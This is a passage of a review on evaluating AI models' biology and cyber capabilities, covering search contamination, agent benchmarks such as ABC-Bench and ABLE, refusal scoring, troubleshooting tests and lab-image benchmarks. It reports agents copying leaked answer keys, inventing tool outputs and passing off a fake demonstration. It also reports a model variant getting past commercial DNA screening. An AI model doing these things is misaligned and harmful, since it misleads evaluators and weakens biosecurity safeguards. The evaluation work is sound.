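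These results make it hard to attribute retrieval ability to a model alone. Agents that could search the web and run code still failed often, so an evaluator can't assume that a model with a browser can find everything on the internet. But one free program brought the weakest system close to the strongest without any change to the models. A low retrieval score could go out of date when somebody publishes a better tool, even if there has been no new model release to prompt a retest. The test is also stricter than some tasks require, because dating an outbreak requires nearly every record, while other work may need only a few.

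### When the answers are online

Browsing can also make scores too high, because many benchmarks are public and an agent that searches for a question may find a web page that includes the answer. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found this happening with search agents from the company Perplexity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many academic subjects, the agents retrieved copies of the exam from the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face for about 3% of questions. In one case an agent worked out its own answer, found the official one and switched to it.

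When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Since these were about 3% of the exam, the total score changed by half a point at most. This could change the order of two closely matched models, but it accounts for little of the gain from search. One of the agents scored roughly three times as high with search as without it, and blocking Hugging Face reduced its score only modestly. But other websites may also have contained answers.

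Wang and colleagues looked for leaks beyond Hugging Face, using six sets of medical questions. They distinguished search results that only pointed to a benchmark, pages with the question or its source but not the answer, and pages with both question and answer. On MedMCQA, an older set taken from Indian medical entrance exams, their main agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and got about 95% of those right. They estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4% on the sets they studied.

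How often an agent finds leaked answers is a poor guide to how much they help it. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the answers to 60 of 100 questions from another medical set, but it could already answer 97% of the questions without search, and search raised its score only to 99%. On the harder MedXpertQA, search raised the main agent's score from 28.5% to 40.6%. Wang and colleagues detected leaked answers for only 23 of the 2,450 questions. Even if the agent would otherwise have got all 23 wrong, the leaks they detected account for less than one point of the 12-point gain.

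The difference between finding a source and finding an answer key matters more in a hazard test than in a test of reasoning. Wang and colleagues treat finding the article a question came from as contamination, because it may let the agent skip reasoning that the test was meant to measure. But if an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can use published science, finding the right article is part of that ability. Finding an answer key isn't, because a real project doesn't come with one. WMDP's questions are public, so an agent with a browser could score high by finding either the source articles or the answer key.

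Evaluators can start by running the same questions with search on and off, then blocking sites known to host the answers. Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. This lowered scores on two of their three benchmarks, which suggests that later pages had raised them. Site blocking and date limits both miss some pages, because people copy questions to other sites and some pages have no recorded date. Evaluators can also inspect the pages an agent visited, if the developer discloses them. Wang and colleagues used another model to look for answers in the retrieved text. On one set where people had checked the results, it found 83% of the leaked answers.

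Keeping the questions private avoids most of the problem, and AISI does this with its chemistry and biology sets. Wang and colleagues also recommend sandboxes, in which every agent searches the same fixed collection of documents and cannot reach the live internet. A sandbox makes comparisons fairer, but the score will be too low if the collection leaves out useful pages that a real user could find. Models can't answer questions about very recent facts, like those in *LiveBrowseComp*, from memory or old answer keys, but the questions have to be replaced as models learn the facts. Replacing them would be expensive for hazard tests, which need expert writers.

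## Running code and specialist software in biology

After finding the right page, a person doing a biology task often still has to clean data, run a design program or write instructions for a laboratory robot. An agent that can run code may do this work itself. Some LAB-Bench questions come close to testing this ability because they ask for calculations that one line of code can do. However, the model still only picks an answer, while agent tests grade the finished work.

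### What an agent test consists of

In an agent test, the evaluator writes a task and sets up a sandbox, an isolated computer where the agent can run programs without affecting anything outside. The agent can use the tools in the sandbox for a limited number of steps, then submits its work, such as a script, a data file or a ranked list. A program checks the work against criteria the evaluator set beforehand.

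*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, includes a task in which an agent writes a Python script to make a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA, a routine procedure. The agent gets a description of the robot and the liquids on its plate, along with a command line, web search and a simulator that shows whether the script runs. A grading program then checks whether the script uses the right liquids in the right amounts and incubates the mixture correctly, giving part of the mark for each criterion met.

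A multiple-choice version might have the model choose the correct volume from four options, which would reveal that it needs to calculate a volume. In the agent version, the model has to work out which quantities matter, calculate them all and put them into a working program, so guessing scores almost nothing. But a single mistyped name can stop a script even if its biology is correct.

Some outputs vary too much for a simple check. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) has ten data-analysis tasks, each built around a different organism, virus or ecosystem. It uses another language model to compare the agent's output with the known result. This lets evaluators grade more kinds of work, but the grading model's mistakes affect the score.

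The choice of tools affects the score too. While developing the robot task, Liu and colleagues noticed that agents kept looking up the instruction manual for the DNA-joining kit but couldn't open it with their web tool. People doing the same task could read the manual online, so the team put a copy in the sandbox. Without that copy, a low score would partly have reflected the web tool's inability to open the manual.

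### ABC-Bench

ABC-Bench has two other tasks. In fragment design, the agent divides a long DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier can make and a laboratory can join. The screening task tests whether an agent could get DNA orders past the software that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. Liu and colleagues withhold the prompt for this task. All three tasks correspond to steps on a possible route to a hazardous sequence, but the benchmark does not test many other steps.

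The team ran eight models ten times on every task. For comparison, they hired biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and at least two years of Python. Each had up to five hours per task, and together they worked for 175 hours. The table gives average scores out of 1, excluding anything a model refused to attempt. The share it refused is in brackets.

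| | Fragment design | Screening | Robot script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (52%) | no score (90%) | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (50%) | no score (100%) | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (58%) | no score (100%) | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 (28%) | no score (100%) | 0.73 (10%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
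| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 (1%) | 0.44 (1%) | 0.73 |
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Every score in the table is above the experts' average, often by a wide margin, but the experts' own scores varied widely. For fragment design, the experts' average, combined with the percentile ranks that Liu and colleagues publish, implies that about seven of the twelve experts scored zero or nearly zero, four scored around 0.75 and one got full marks. Kimi K2.5 scored more than double the experts' average but did no better than the five experts who managed the task.

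Many of the zeros probably reflect difficulty with programming more than with biology. Liu and colleagues corrected simple slips such as bad indentation before marking, but programs with errors in their logic still lost marks. They point out that an expert would normally design fragments with dedicated software or by hand instead of writing a Python script. The experts did have the advantage of an earlier version of the instructions, which contained more hints. Even so, the comparison shows only that agents beat biologists at biology done in Python, not at biology in general.

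Models scored lower on the screening task. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any published method for it, whereas methods for designing fragments and programming the robot are public. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* suggests that the screening task may be the most relevant of the three to biosecurity, because it depends most on biological creativity and the experts were most competitive on it. Claude Sonnet 4 outscored only about half of the experts on this task.

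The explanation is plausible, but this benchmark can't establish it. The screening task includes the main requirements of fragment design and adds several more, so scores would probably drop even if somebody had published a method. Only four of the eight models have a score on the screening task, and the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI aren't among them.

The robot scores come from a simulator, but in three trials on a real robot, scripts written by an OpenAI model assembled the DNA correctly.

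### Choosing and operating design software

A second SecureBio benchmark tests whether agents can use biological AI models, such as programs that predict a protein's shape or propose new proteins. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) divided a dual-use protein design project into a planning task and eight tasks that carry out the plan. They tested 15 models and ran each task ten times. Seven models refused every task. The table shows average scores for three of the other eight models, and for 11 experts who did three of the tasks.

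| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | gpt-oss-120b | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the project | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Find the protein's structure | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | |
| Prepare the structure file | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | |
| Identify parts to preserve | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.89 | |
| Develop a design strategy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.00 | |
| Choose a design program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
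| Run the design program | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Choose a checking program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| Pick the best designs | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote the most complete plans and was better than any other model at identifying which parts of the protein a designer must preserve. It made little or no use of tools on that identification task, so Cai and colleagues suspect that it was reciting its training data. An exam on protein design might have ranked it first, even though it scored zero at running the design program.

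Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 failed for a different reason. They often stopped early, without calling any tools or carrying out their plans. They averaged 0.48 and 0.29 at running the design program, but 0.96 and 0.97 in the few runs where they kept going. If the abandoned runs scored zero, DeepSeek's averages imply that it kept going in only three of ten. Still, three nearly perfect runs are hard to explain if the model doesn't know how to do the task. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also sometimes invented a tool's output instead of running the tool.

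Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get full marks at least once on each of the eight tasks after planning, but this doesn't show that it could complete the project reliably. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of an unbroken run by multiplying the rates of full marks. Gemini's rates were 100% on four tasks and 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% on the others, which gives about 2.7%. The estimate assumes that the steps are independent. It also requires full marks at every step, which is probably too strict. However, the estimate could be too high because each task started from a correct version of the previous step and the software was already installed, so an agent working alone would meet problems that the test removed.

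*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested the same ability in newer models. In the first part, which was close to an open-book exam, seven agents with web access had to name a suitable program for a biological job. In one version they chose from a list of 53 programs, where guessing is far less likely to succeed than with four options, and in another they had no list. When the question described only what the program had to do, six of the seven agents scored above 80% with the list. On questions that described a whole project, scores were mostly between 30% and 70%. However, the two sets used different questions, and some of the project questions may have been harder, so the added context may not have caused the drop.

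Lee and colleagues then gave agents the code for two programs and asked them to run each one. The first task was to reproduce calculations from a published paper on how viral proteins might change to escape antibodies. The team had removed the results from both the paper and the code. The second task was to redesign a protein with a program called ESM3. One version of this task used green fluorescent protein, a harmless glowing protein that biologists use as a marker.

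Most of the agents that attempted these tasks could do them, but few succeeded every time. On the glowing protein task, many of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from one mistake in reading the data file, which gave its designs the wrong length. GPT-5.5 sometimes submitted a sequence without the required first building block, even though the omission was visible in its own output. Grok 4.3 often gave up when it found the computer had no graphics processor, although it had been told in its instructions that the machine was powerful enough. It then produced a "demonstration" that never ran ESM3.

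Lee and colleagues expected agents to do better when told more biology. The agents did so on the glowing protein, but not reliably elsewhere, and on an influenza protein they did worse as the instructions became more detailed. The researchers suspect that the added detail led the agents to focus on one source of data at the expense of another they also needed. They also think many failures would disappear if someone, even a person who had never used the software, stayed involved and asked the agent to check its work. If so, scores for agents working alone underestimate what an agent and a moderately careful person could do together.

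The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, treats such evaluations as support for the concern that agents may reduce the expertise that specialised biological tools require. That reading seems fair for the early steps of choosing and starting a program. However, neither ABLE nor the RAND study compared people working with and without an agent, or tested in a laboratory whether the designed proteins function.

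### The same science with and without code

When an agent fails one of these tasks, the score alone doesn't show whether it lacked the biological knowledge or mishandled the software. *Same Biology, Different Scores* tries to separate the two with DISSECT, a benchmark of nine tasks that includes matched pairs. Both halves of a pair test the same science, but only one requires code. In an invented, harmless example, one half might ask a model to explain how to find the places where an enzyme cuts a piece of DNA, and the other might ask it to write a program that lists those places for DNA in a file. If the model explains the method well but writes a bad program, the biology was probably not the obstacle.

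There were two such pairs, one in molecular biology and one in biosecurity reasoning. Some models scored near the maximum without code and near zero when they had to run code. The models' ranking could also change between the two halves of a pair, which makes it doubtful that "biology capability" is one quantity. Two pairs are very little evidence, and the paper calls it preliminary, but the results fit what happened to gpt-oss-120b in ABLE.

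A simple model shows why the ranking can change. Let K be the chance that a model knows the science a task needs, and E the chance that it carries out the work correctly if it does. Its chance of success is then K × E. With invented numbers:

| Model | Knows the science (K) | Carries it out (E) | Succeeds as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| C | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

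Model A scores far higher than B on a knowledge test, although B succeeds five times as often on the agent test. A's knowledge score therefore greatly overstates what it can do unaided as an agent. But the agent test gives A and C the same score, even though A knows more biology. Someone who can program but knows little biology could get a great deal of help from A by asking it for the science and writing the code themselves. A better scaffold might also raise A's agent score quickly, whereas C would still need to find the biology elsewhere, perhaps by searching.

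An evaluator would therefore be wrong to take A's 9.5% as proof that it lacks dangerous knowledge, or its 95% as proof that it could do the work alone. The two scores together are much more useful than either one. Averaging them, or averaging many agent tasks into one number, loses this information. The blogger acribbs similarly complains in *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?* that pooled scores mix skills as different as choosing a tool, recovering from a corrupted file and judging whether a result makes sense.

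In DISSECT, access to code could make models worse at tasks that mostly required reasoning. Evaluators who give every model the fullest set of tools may therefore underestimate some models.

### One model on both kinds of test

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on four question sets as well as ABC-Bench and ABLE. OpenAI had switched off the external filter that blocks dangerous biological requests, but the model could still refuse them.

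| Test | Type | GPT-5.5's score | Standing among models SecureBio had tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Questions | 52.0% | Highest |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Questions | 56.2% | Behind only Claude Opus 4, which refused over half |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Questions | 64.7% | Behind Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
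| World Class Bio | Questions | 53.2% | Behind three earlier OpenAI models, which each refused about 16% |
| ABC-Bench | Agent | Varied by task | Equal to or above GPT-5.4 on each task, but no record |
| ABLE | Agent | Varied by task | Similar to leading models when it didn't refuse |

GPT-5.5 ranked at or near the top on the question sets and outscored essentially every human expert who had taken them. It did well on the agent tests but did not stand out. SecureBio's staff judged its biological reasoning on ABC-Bench to be good, but the model sometimes made simple errors with tools, such as submitting a Python script with faulty indentation. DISSECT found a larger gap of this kind.

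The difference between GPT-5.5's standing on the question sets and its standing on the other tests could easily be smaller than it looks. Other models already have perfect scores on two of the three ABC-Bench tasks, so GPT-5.5 could at best have tied them. No model is close to the maximum score on any of the question sets, so a new model can still take the lead there. On ABLE, GPT-5.5 refused so often that SecureBio found it hard to conclude much from the remaining results.

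### Refusals

If an evaluator marks refusals as wrong answers, a model that refuses a task it could do gets the same score as one that can't do it. Attackers can sometimes get past refusals, so a low score under this marking doesn't rule out hazard.

Evaluators often respond by reporting a refusal-corrected score, which is the average over only the questions or tasks the model agreed to attempt. If r is the share it refused and a is its average on the rest, then

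score with refusals counted as zero = (1 − r) × a

and the refusal-corrected score is a. Claude Opus 4.6 got full marks on the fragment-design samples it attempted in ABC-Bench but refused 58% of them. Its corrected score is 1.00, the best of the eight models. If refusals counted as zero, it would score 0.42, and Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 would both rank well above it. LatchBio, a company that builds biology benchmarks, also leaves refusals out of its main measure, on the grounds that a model can only demonstrate ability on questions it attempts and that counting refusals as failures would penalise its safeguards.

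The correction works if the refused tasks are about as hard as the others, but often they won't be. Suppose a model can complete 90% of 60 routine tasks and 30% of 40 specialised ones, for a true average of 66%. If it refuses all the specialised tasks because they sound more dangerous, its corrected score is 90%. The corrected score can also be too low, because recognising that a task is dangerous takes some knowledge, and a model may refuse the tasks it understands best.

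An evaluator who makes no assumptions about the refused tasks can only set limits on a model's score. The lower limit is the score if the model would have failed every task it refused, and the upper limit is the score if it would have succeeded at all of them. For Claude Opus 4.6 on fragment design, the limits are 0.42 and 1.00. For a model that refuses 90% of a test, they are 90 percentage points apart, whatever it scores on the rest. Claude Opus 4's lead over GPT-5.5 on the pathogen questions is that kind of result, so it is very weak evidence of which model knows more.

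Refusals also leave small samples. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at least 20 times on each ABLE task. If a model refused 18 of 20 runs and succeeded in the other two, its corrected score would be 100%, but a model that succeeds half the time would get the same two successes a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for two successes in two runs is about 16% to 100%. Even a full set of 20 runs only measures how reliably a model does one task. The RAND agents' reliability varied with the protein, so good results on one protein may not carry over to another.

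It can be unclear what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.5 often declined an ABLE task, offered a safer alternative, and then did work that met some of the original criteria. All of its planning runs contained a refusal, so it has no corrected score for planning, but many of the plans earned marks. The uncorrected planning score is therefore better evidence of what the model can do.

Many refusals come from a provider's filter rather than the model. *Evaluating calibrated refusal* (2026) tests agents on biotechnology work, including an experiment in which they only had to judge whether somebody should accept a task. It found that a provider's filter most often blocked the request before the agent had begun to reason. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that GPT-5.5, in one scaffold, refused 60% of the routine tasks, and that the filter accounted for two thirds of those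 refusals. *RefusalBench* found that refusals of biology prompts depended strongly on the provider, and attributes the high rate for Anthropic's models more to the route by which users reach them than to the models themselves. Someone testing the same model through another route might get a different score.

Adding tools can trigger refusals too. In DISSECT, some models refused tasks when they had a tool interface and accepted them when they didn't. An evaluator who compared only the raw scores might conclude that those models couldn't use the tools.

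The most direct solution is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training, to measure what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the version that OpenAI planned to launch refused ABC-Bench's screening task outright. A variant that didn't refuse set a new record on the task, getting past a commercial screening algorithm in the large majority of attempts, though by a method that SecureBio says would be inconvenient in practice. The refusal is useful evidence about the product's safeguards, but a score of zero for the launch version would have hidden what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

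## Troubleshooting experiments and reading laboratory images

The tasks in ABC-Bench and ABLE end with a design or script on a computer. Somebody then has to use it in a laboratory, where experiments often fail without an error message. Troubleshooting tests measure whether a model can help when this happens. Each question describes or shows an experiment going wrong, and the model has to work out the cause or decide what to do next.

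### Why finding a fault differs from recalling a fact

Baking bread is a harmless example of how troubleshooting differs from recall. Anyone can answer "Which gas does yeast give off?" by remembering the answer or looking it up. A baker whose loaf came out dense has to work out why. The yeast might have been dead, the dough might not have risen for long enough, or there might have been too much flour. Someone could know every textbook fact about yeast and still not know which of these happened.

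A photograph of the cut loaf can help identify the cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the three causes are equally likely, and that a pattern of large holes appears in 60% of loaves that rose too briefly and in 15% of loaves with either of the other faults. Anyone who sees and recognises the pattern can raise the probability of a short rise from 33% to 67%. A beginner who doesn't know that the holes matter probably won't mention them, so an adviser who gets only the beginner's written description stays at 33%.

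The next step also depends on how long each test takes, not just on which cause is most likely. Testing the yeast in warm water takes ten minutes, so it may be worth doing first even though dead yeast is now an unlikely explanation.

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, exam-style benchmarks miss a major part of laboratory work: interpreting ambiguous results, often by eye, and choosing what to do next. Researchers share much of the necessary knowledge in lab meetings and corridor conversations, and it never reaches a textbook.

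### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is the usual name for such know-how. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak define it in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* as skills and insights that people have but find hard to document or teach, because they come from experience, context or muscle memory. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as pipetting well. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members coordinate their expertise.

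A question test can cover only what its writers can put into words or pictures. Words and photographs can show what a contaminated dish looks like, but they can't teach somatic knowledge, which is physical skill such as a steady hand. Sceptics of AI-driven biological risk therefore object that question tests leave out the skill that matters most. Ho and Berg think this objection is somewhat overstated, because expert virologists don't seem to regard somatic knowledge as much more important than the other obstacles.

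Jia and colleagues go further and argue that the basic manual skills are fairly easy to learn. They estimate how long a beginner needs to learn each kind of laboratory skill.

| Skill | Time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
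| Diagnosing failures that the documentation doesn't cover | Years |

If these estimates are right, question tests leave out the skills that people learn fastest and cover some that take years. But the evidence for the estimates is weaker than it looks. Jia and colleagues point to the number of people who learn laboratory work, including the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Students generally have teachers and an equipped laboratory, so their success shows less about what a person could learn alone. The essay also cites amateurs who work at home.

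The same essay argues that some expert judgement is hard to acquire but unnecessary for a dangerous outcome. If so, a high troubleshooting score would partly measure help that an attacker doesn't need. A lack of manual skill and expert judgement is also only part of what holds novices back. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models in a 2025 laboratory study had often given participants incorrect advice.

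### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure the judgement that experts can put into words. It recruited 68 virologists, with an average of nearly six years of research experience, to contribute more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

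The questions concern standard virology methods with dual-use potential. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and material it considered too hazardous. It points out that the test doesn't measure hazard as such, because researchers use all of these methods every day for beneficial work.

In the usual format, a question has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A random selection of at least one statement has a 1 in 15 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,023 chance with ten, compared with 1 in 4 for a random guess on WMDP.

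For a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions in their own areas of expertise and let them use the internet, and the virologists averaged 22.1%. All-or-nothing marking makes scores look low. Suppose a question has six statements and a person judges each correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the question right is then p⁶. An expert who is right about 78% of the statements would score about 22%, and scoring 52% would take about 90%. If SecureBio marked the experts this way, they may have been right about most of the individual statements.

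Each answer in the key is the consensus of a few virologists, so the experts' low average partly reflects how often one specialist disagrees with several others. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training data contains the views of many specialists. It also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and the key may be wrong on some of these.

| Model | Date | VCT score | Standing among the experts |
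|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75th percentile |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | 81st percentile |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% | Ahead of 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | Ahead of all |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% | Far above the average |

According to SecureBio, GPT-5.5 was the second model to outscore every expert, after Gemini 3.1 Pro. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which has the newest figure, puts GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of its chart alongside Claude Opus 5.5 and gives the expert baseline as 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra's score excludes questions it refused.

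The model also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, an updated version that SecureBio describes as more resistant to shortcuts. If the model had relied heavily on shortcuts in the original test, it should have scored lower on VCT-v2, unless the new questions are easier in some other way. Most of its original score therefore probably reflects real ability.

Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. Because the test is difficult and focuses on tacit knowledge, they think that outscoring experts on it is unusually good evidence that a model could help an amateur, though their general doubts about high scores still apply.

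Asking a good troubleshooting question already takes expertise, which is one reason for scepticism. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and AI models themselves can get a beginner far enough to get stuck. That is plausible, but VCT can't confirm it because experts wrote all the questions and chose which details to include. A beginner might leave out the detail that matters, and a model could ask for it in a real conversation but not in a single-turn test. VCT could therefore overstate how well a model helps a beginner who asks once, and understate how well it helps over a long conversation.

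### What a text-only version omits

A photograph partly solves the beginner's problem, because the user can show the result without knowing which features matter. Some developers nevertheless run only the questions without pictures. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open-weight model, uses the July 2026 release of VCT-v2, which has 279 questions, compared with 322 in the original. Reflection excluded the 172 that require images and ran the remaining 107.

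Beam scored 52% on these questions, compared with 21.1% for experts and 56.4% for GLM-5.2, the best of the 13 models compared. The question set is small, so the gap between Beam and GLM-5.2 is only about five questions.

Beam's 52% is not directly comparable to GPT-5.5's 52.0%, because GPT-5.5 took the original test, in which more than two thirds of the questions have images. If Beam took all 279 questions and got every image question wrong, it would score 0.52 × 107 / 279, or about 20%, which is slightly below the expert baseline. It would score about 32% if it got 20% of the image questions right, and about 82% if it got them all right. Reflection warns against treating its result as a score on the complete test.

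Leaving out the images doesn't always change the comparison with experts. On the text-only part of the original VCT, OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as virologists, according to *llms outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*. It also scored about twice the experts' average on the full test. Evaluators can't assume the same for other models, because one with weaker vision could do just as well on the text and much worse on the pictures.

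### When models passed the experts

The UK AI Security Institute tests troubleshooting with text and with images separately, so its results show more clearly how far image reading lagged behind. The text questions are open-ended and cover common problems in experimental work. Other AI models mark the answers. Experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first outscored them in mid-2024, and by the time of the institute's trends report every leading model it tested could do so. The best scores were almost 90% higher than the experts', which in biology would mean about 83%.

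For the image tests, AISI wrote questions as a novice might ask for advice, combining a picture with a short text. The problems include identifying colonies in a petri dish, dealing with contamination and reading test equipment. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks that AISI doesn't name. For a long time, models gave much worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would, but in mid-2025 they outperformed the experts for the first time.

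| Test | Experts' score | First model above the experts |
|---|---|---|
| AISI biology questions | 38% | Start of 2024 |
| VCT | 22.1% | February 2024 |
| AISI text troubleshooting | 44% and 38% | Mid-2024 |
| AISI image troubleshooting | 42%, 48% and 64% | Mid-2025 |

On AISI's tests, models surpassed the experts first at recalling knowledge, then at troubleshooting from text a few months later, and at troubleshooting from images about a year after that. In late 2024, an evaluator who used only text questions would have overestimated how well models could advise someone who showed them a petri dish. By late 2025, an evaluator who still assumed that models were bad at reading images would have underestimated this ability, and a text exam would not have corrected the mistake.

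VCT doesn't fit this order. Most of its questions have images, yet Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already beaten the median expert when it came out in February 2024. This is most likely because the experts scored so low on VCT that a model could beat them while getting most of the questions wrong. Some questions with images may also be answerable from the text alone. The date when models "passed the experts" therefore depends on the experts, the marking and the questions as well as the models, so dates from different tests are only roughly comparable.

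### A robot, a webcam and three DNA assemblies

ABC-Bench includes one laboratory test of whether a model that can write working robot scripts in a simulator can also get a physical robot to assemble DNA. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, partly because it was good at reasoning about images. A webcam photographed the robot's deck, the surface that holds its equipment, so that the model could see where the plates, pipette tips and other modules were. The model then calculated how much of each liquid to move and wrote a script. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment three times, and sequencing confirmed that all three assemblies had worked.

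A human assistant did much of the work. The assistant gave the model the supplier's instructions for the DNA-joining kit, a list of which wells held which liquids, and the starting DNA concentrations. The assistant also loaded each script and copied any error message back to the model, but never corrected the code. Most errors were wrong equipment names or wrong commands for the robot's gripper, and the model consistently fixed them after seeing the message once.

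The scripts succeeded more often on the real robot than in the simulator. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the model, when working alone, didn't always check its scripts, even though it had the software to do so. In the laboratory, the assistant kept passing error messages back to the model until there were no more errors. This takes no knowledge of biology, but it gave the model feedback that it often hadn't obtained on its own.

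Three successes are limited evidence, because a method that worked only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time. The DNA was also an easy case, because it included the supplier's test piece for checking that the kit works. The photographs showed the model a layout, which is much simpler to interpret than a failed result. Liu and colleagues did not run the experiment without photographs, so nobody can tell how much the photographs helped.

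The robot also did the pipetting, so the experiment did not test manual skill. If a robot can do the hardest manual step, a person's lack of skill no longer limits the result, but the person still needs access to the robot and has to prepare it correctly.

### Newer tests of laboratory pictures

Several recent benchmarks test whether models can interpret the kinds of images scientists see while working. *LabOPBench* (2026) gives the model a description of an experiment, one or more pieces of evidence and an open-ended question. The evidence may be a laboratory photograph, an instrument's screen, a microscope image or a chart of measurements. Depending on the question, the model has to identify the state of the experiment, explain a likely cause or risk, or choose an appropriate next action. It also has to decide which evidence matters.

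*VIALS* (2026) has 161 tasks based on life-science images, and its main evaluation ran ten models three times on each task. Many of the images have numbered lanes, each holding a different sample. A correct reading can look like a mistake if it names the lane while the answer key names the sample, because the marking model can't match the two without the image. The benchmark therefore gives the marking model the image in such cases, which make up well under 1% of the total.

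Broader science benchmarks include laboratory pictures too, but not every laboratory task in them requires sight. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) includes photographs of instruments, set-ups and laboratory operations. In its task on planning a laboratory experiment, however, the model gets background information and a list of permitted actions, which it has to put in order. A good score on that task is evidence that the model can plan an experiment, but doesn't show that it can see what went wrong in one.

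*Decoding Scientific Experimental Images* (2026) covers perception, understanding and reasoning, a useful division because a model can fail at any of them. GPT-6.2 Astra still gets nearly four in ten VCT questions wrong, and the score alone doesn't show whether it misread the picture or drew the wrong conclusion from a correct reading. An evaluator could find out by running each question with the picture, with an expert's written description instead, and with neither. If the score rises when the description replaces the picture, the model was misreading the picture. If the score barely falls when both are missing, the model didn't need the picture to answer.

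These benchmarks center on still images. A photograph can show the result of poor technique, such as a contaminated dish, but not the movement that caused it. A model watching video might be able to correct a person's technique as they worked, but a score on still images is weak evidence of whether it could.

Long conversations with experts reveal errors that a single answer may not show. Virologists and microbiologists at SecureBio questioned pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours. They showed one version two figures from an unpublished study, so it can't have remembered the answer from a published paper. It interpreted both correctly and more completely than GPT-5.4 had. But the same version sometimes misread published papers, and under further questioning it defended its false conclusions until the experts pointed out the error. A novice with a failed experiment may not know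 enough to point out such errors.

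## From security questions to attacks with many steps

Evaluators can test hacking more directly than biology. It would be unsafe to let an agent try to make a pathogen, but evaluators can safely let an agent break into an isolated computer that holds nothing valuable. Hacking also takes place mostly in software, so an agent doesn't need manual skill. Cyber tests therefore range from exam questions to simulated attacks on whole networks, and some of the newest involve phones, browsers and databases that people use every day.

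### What each kind of test adds

The simplest test is the cybersecurity part of WMDP. A harmless question of this kind might ask which port web servers normally use for encrypted traffic, and the model would only need to recognise the right number among four options.

A capture-the-flag task is a contained hacking exercise, which the agent solves by finding a hidden string called the flag. In a very easy version, the flag might be in a message with every letter shifted three places along the alphabet. The agent has to identify the pattern, reverse it and check that the result makes sense. A program can mark the task, because an agent that submits the right flag has almost certainly solved it. But these tasks are puzzles that someone built to have a solution, and the agent can take it as given that there is something to find.

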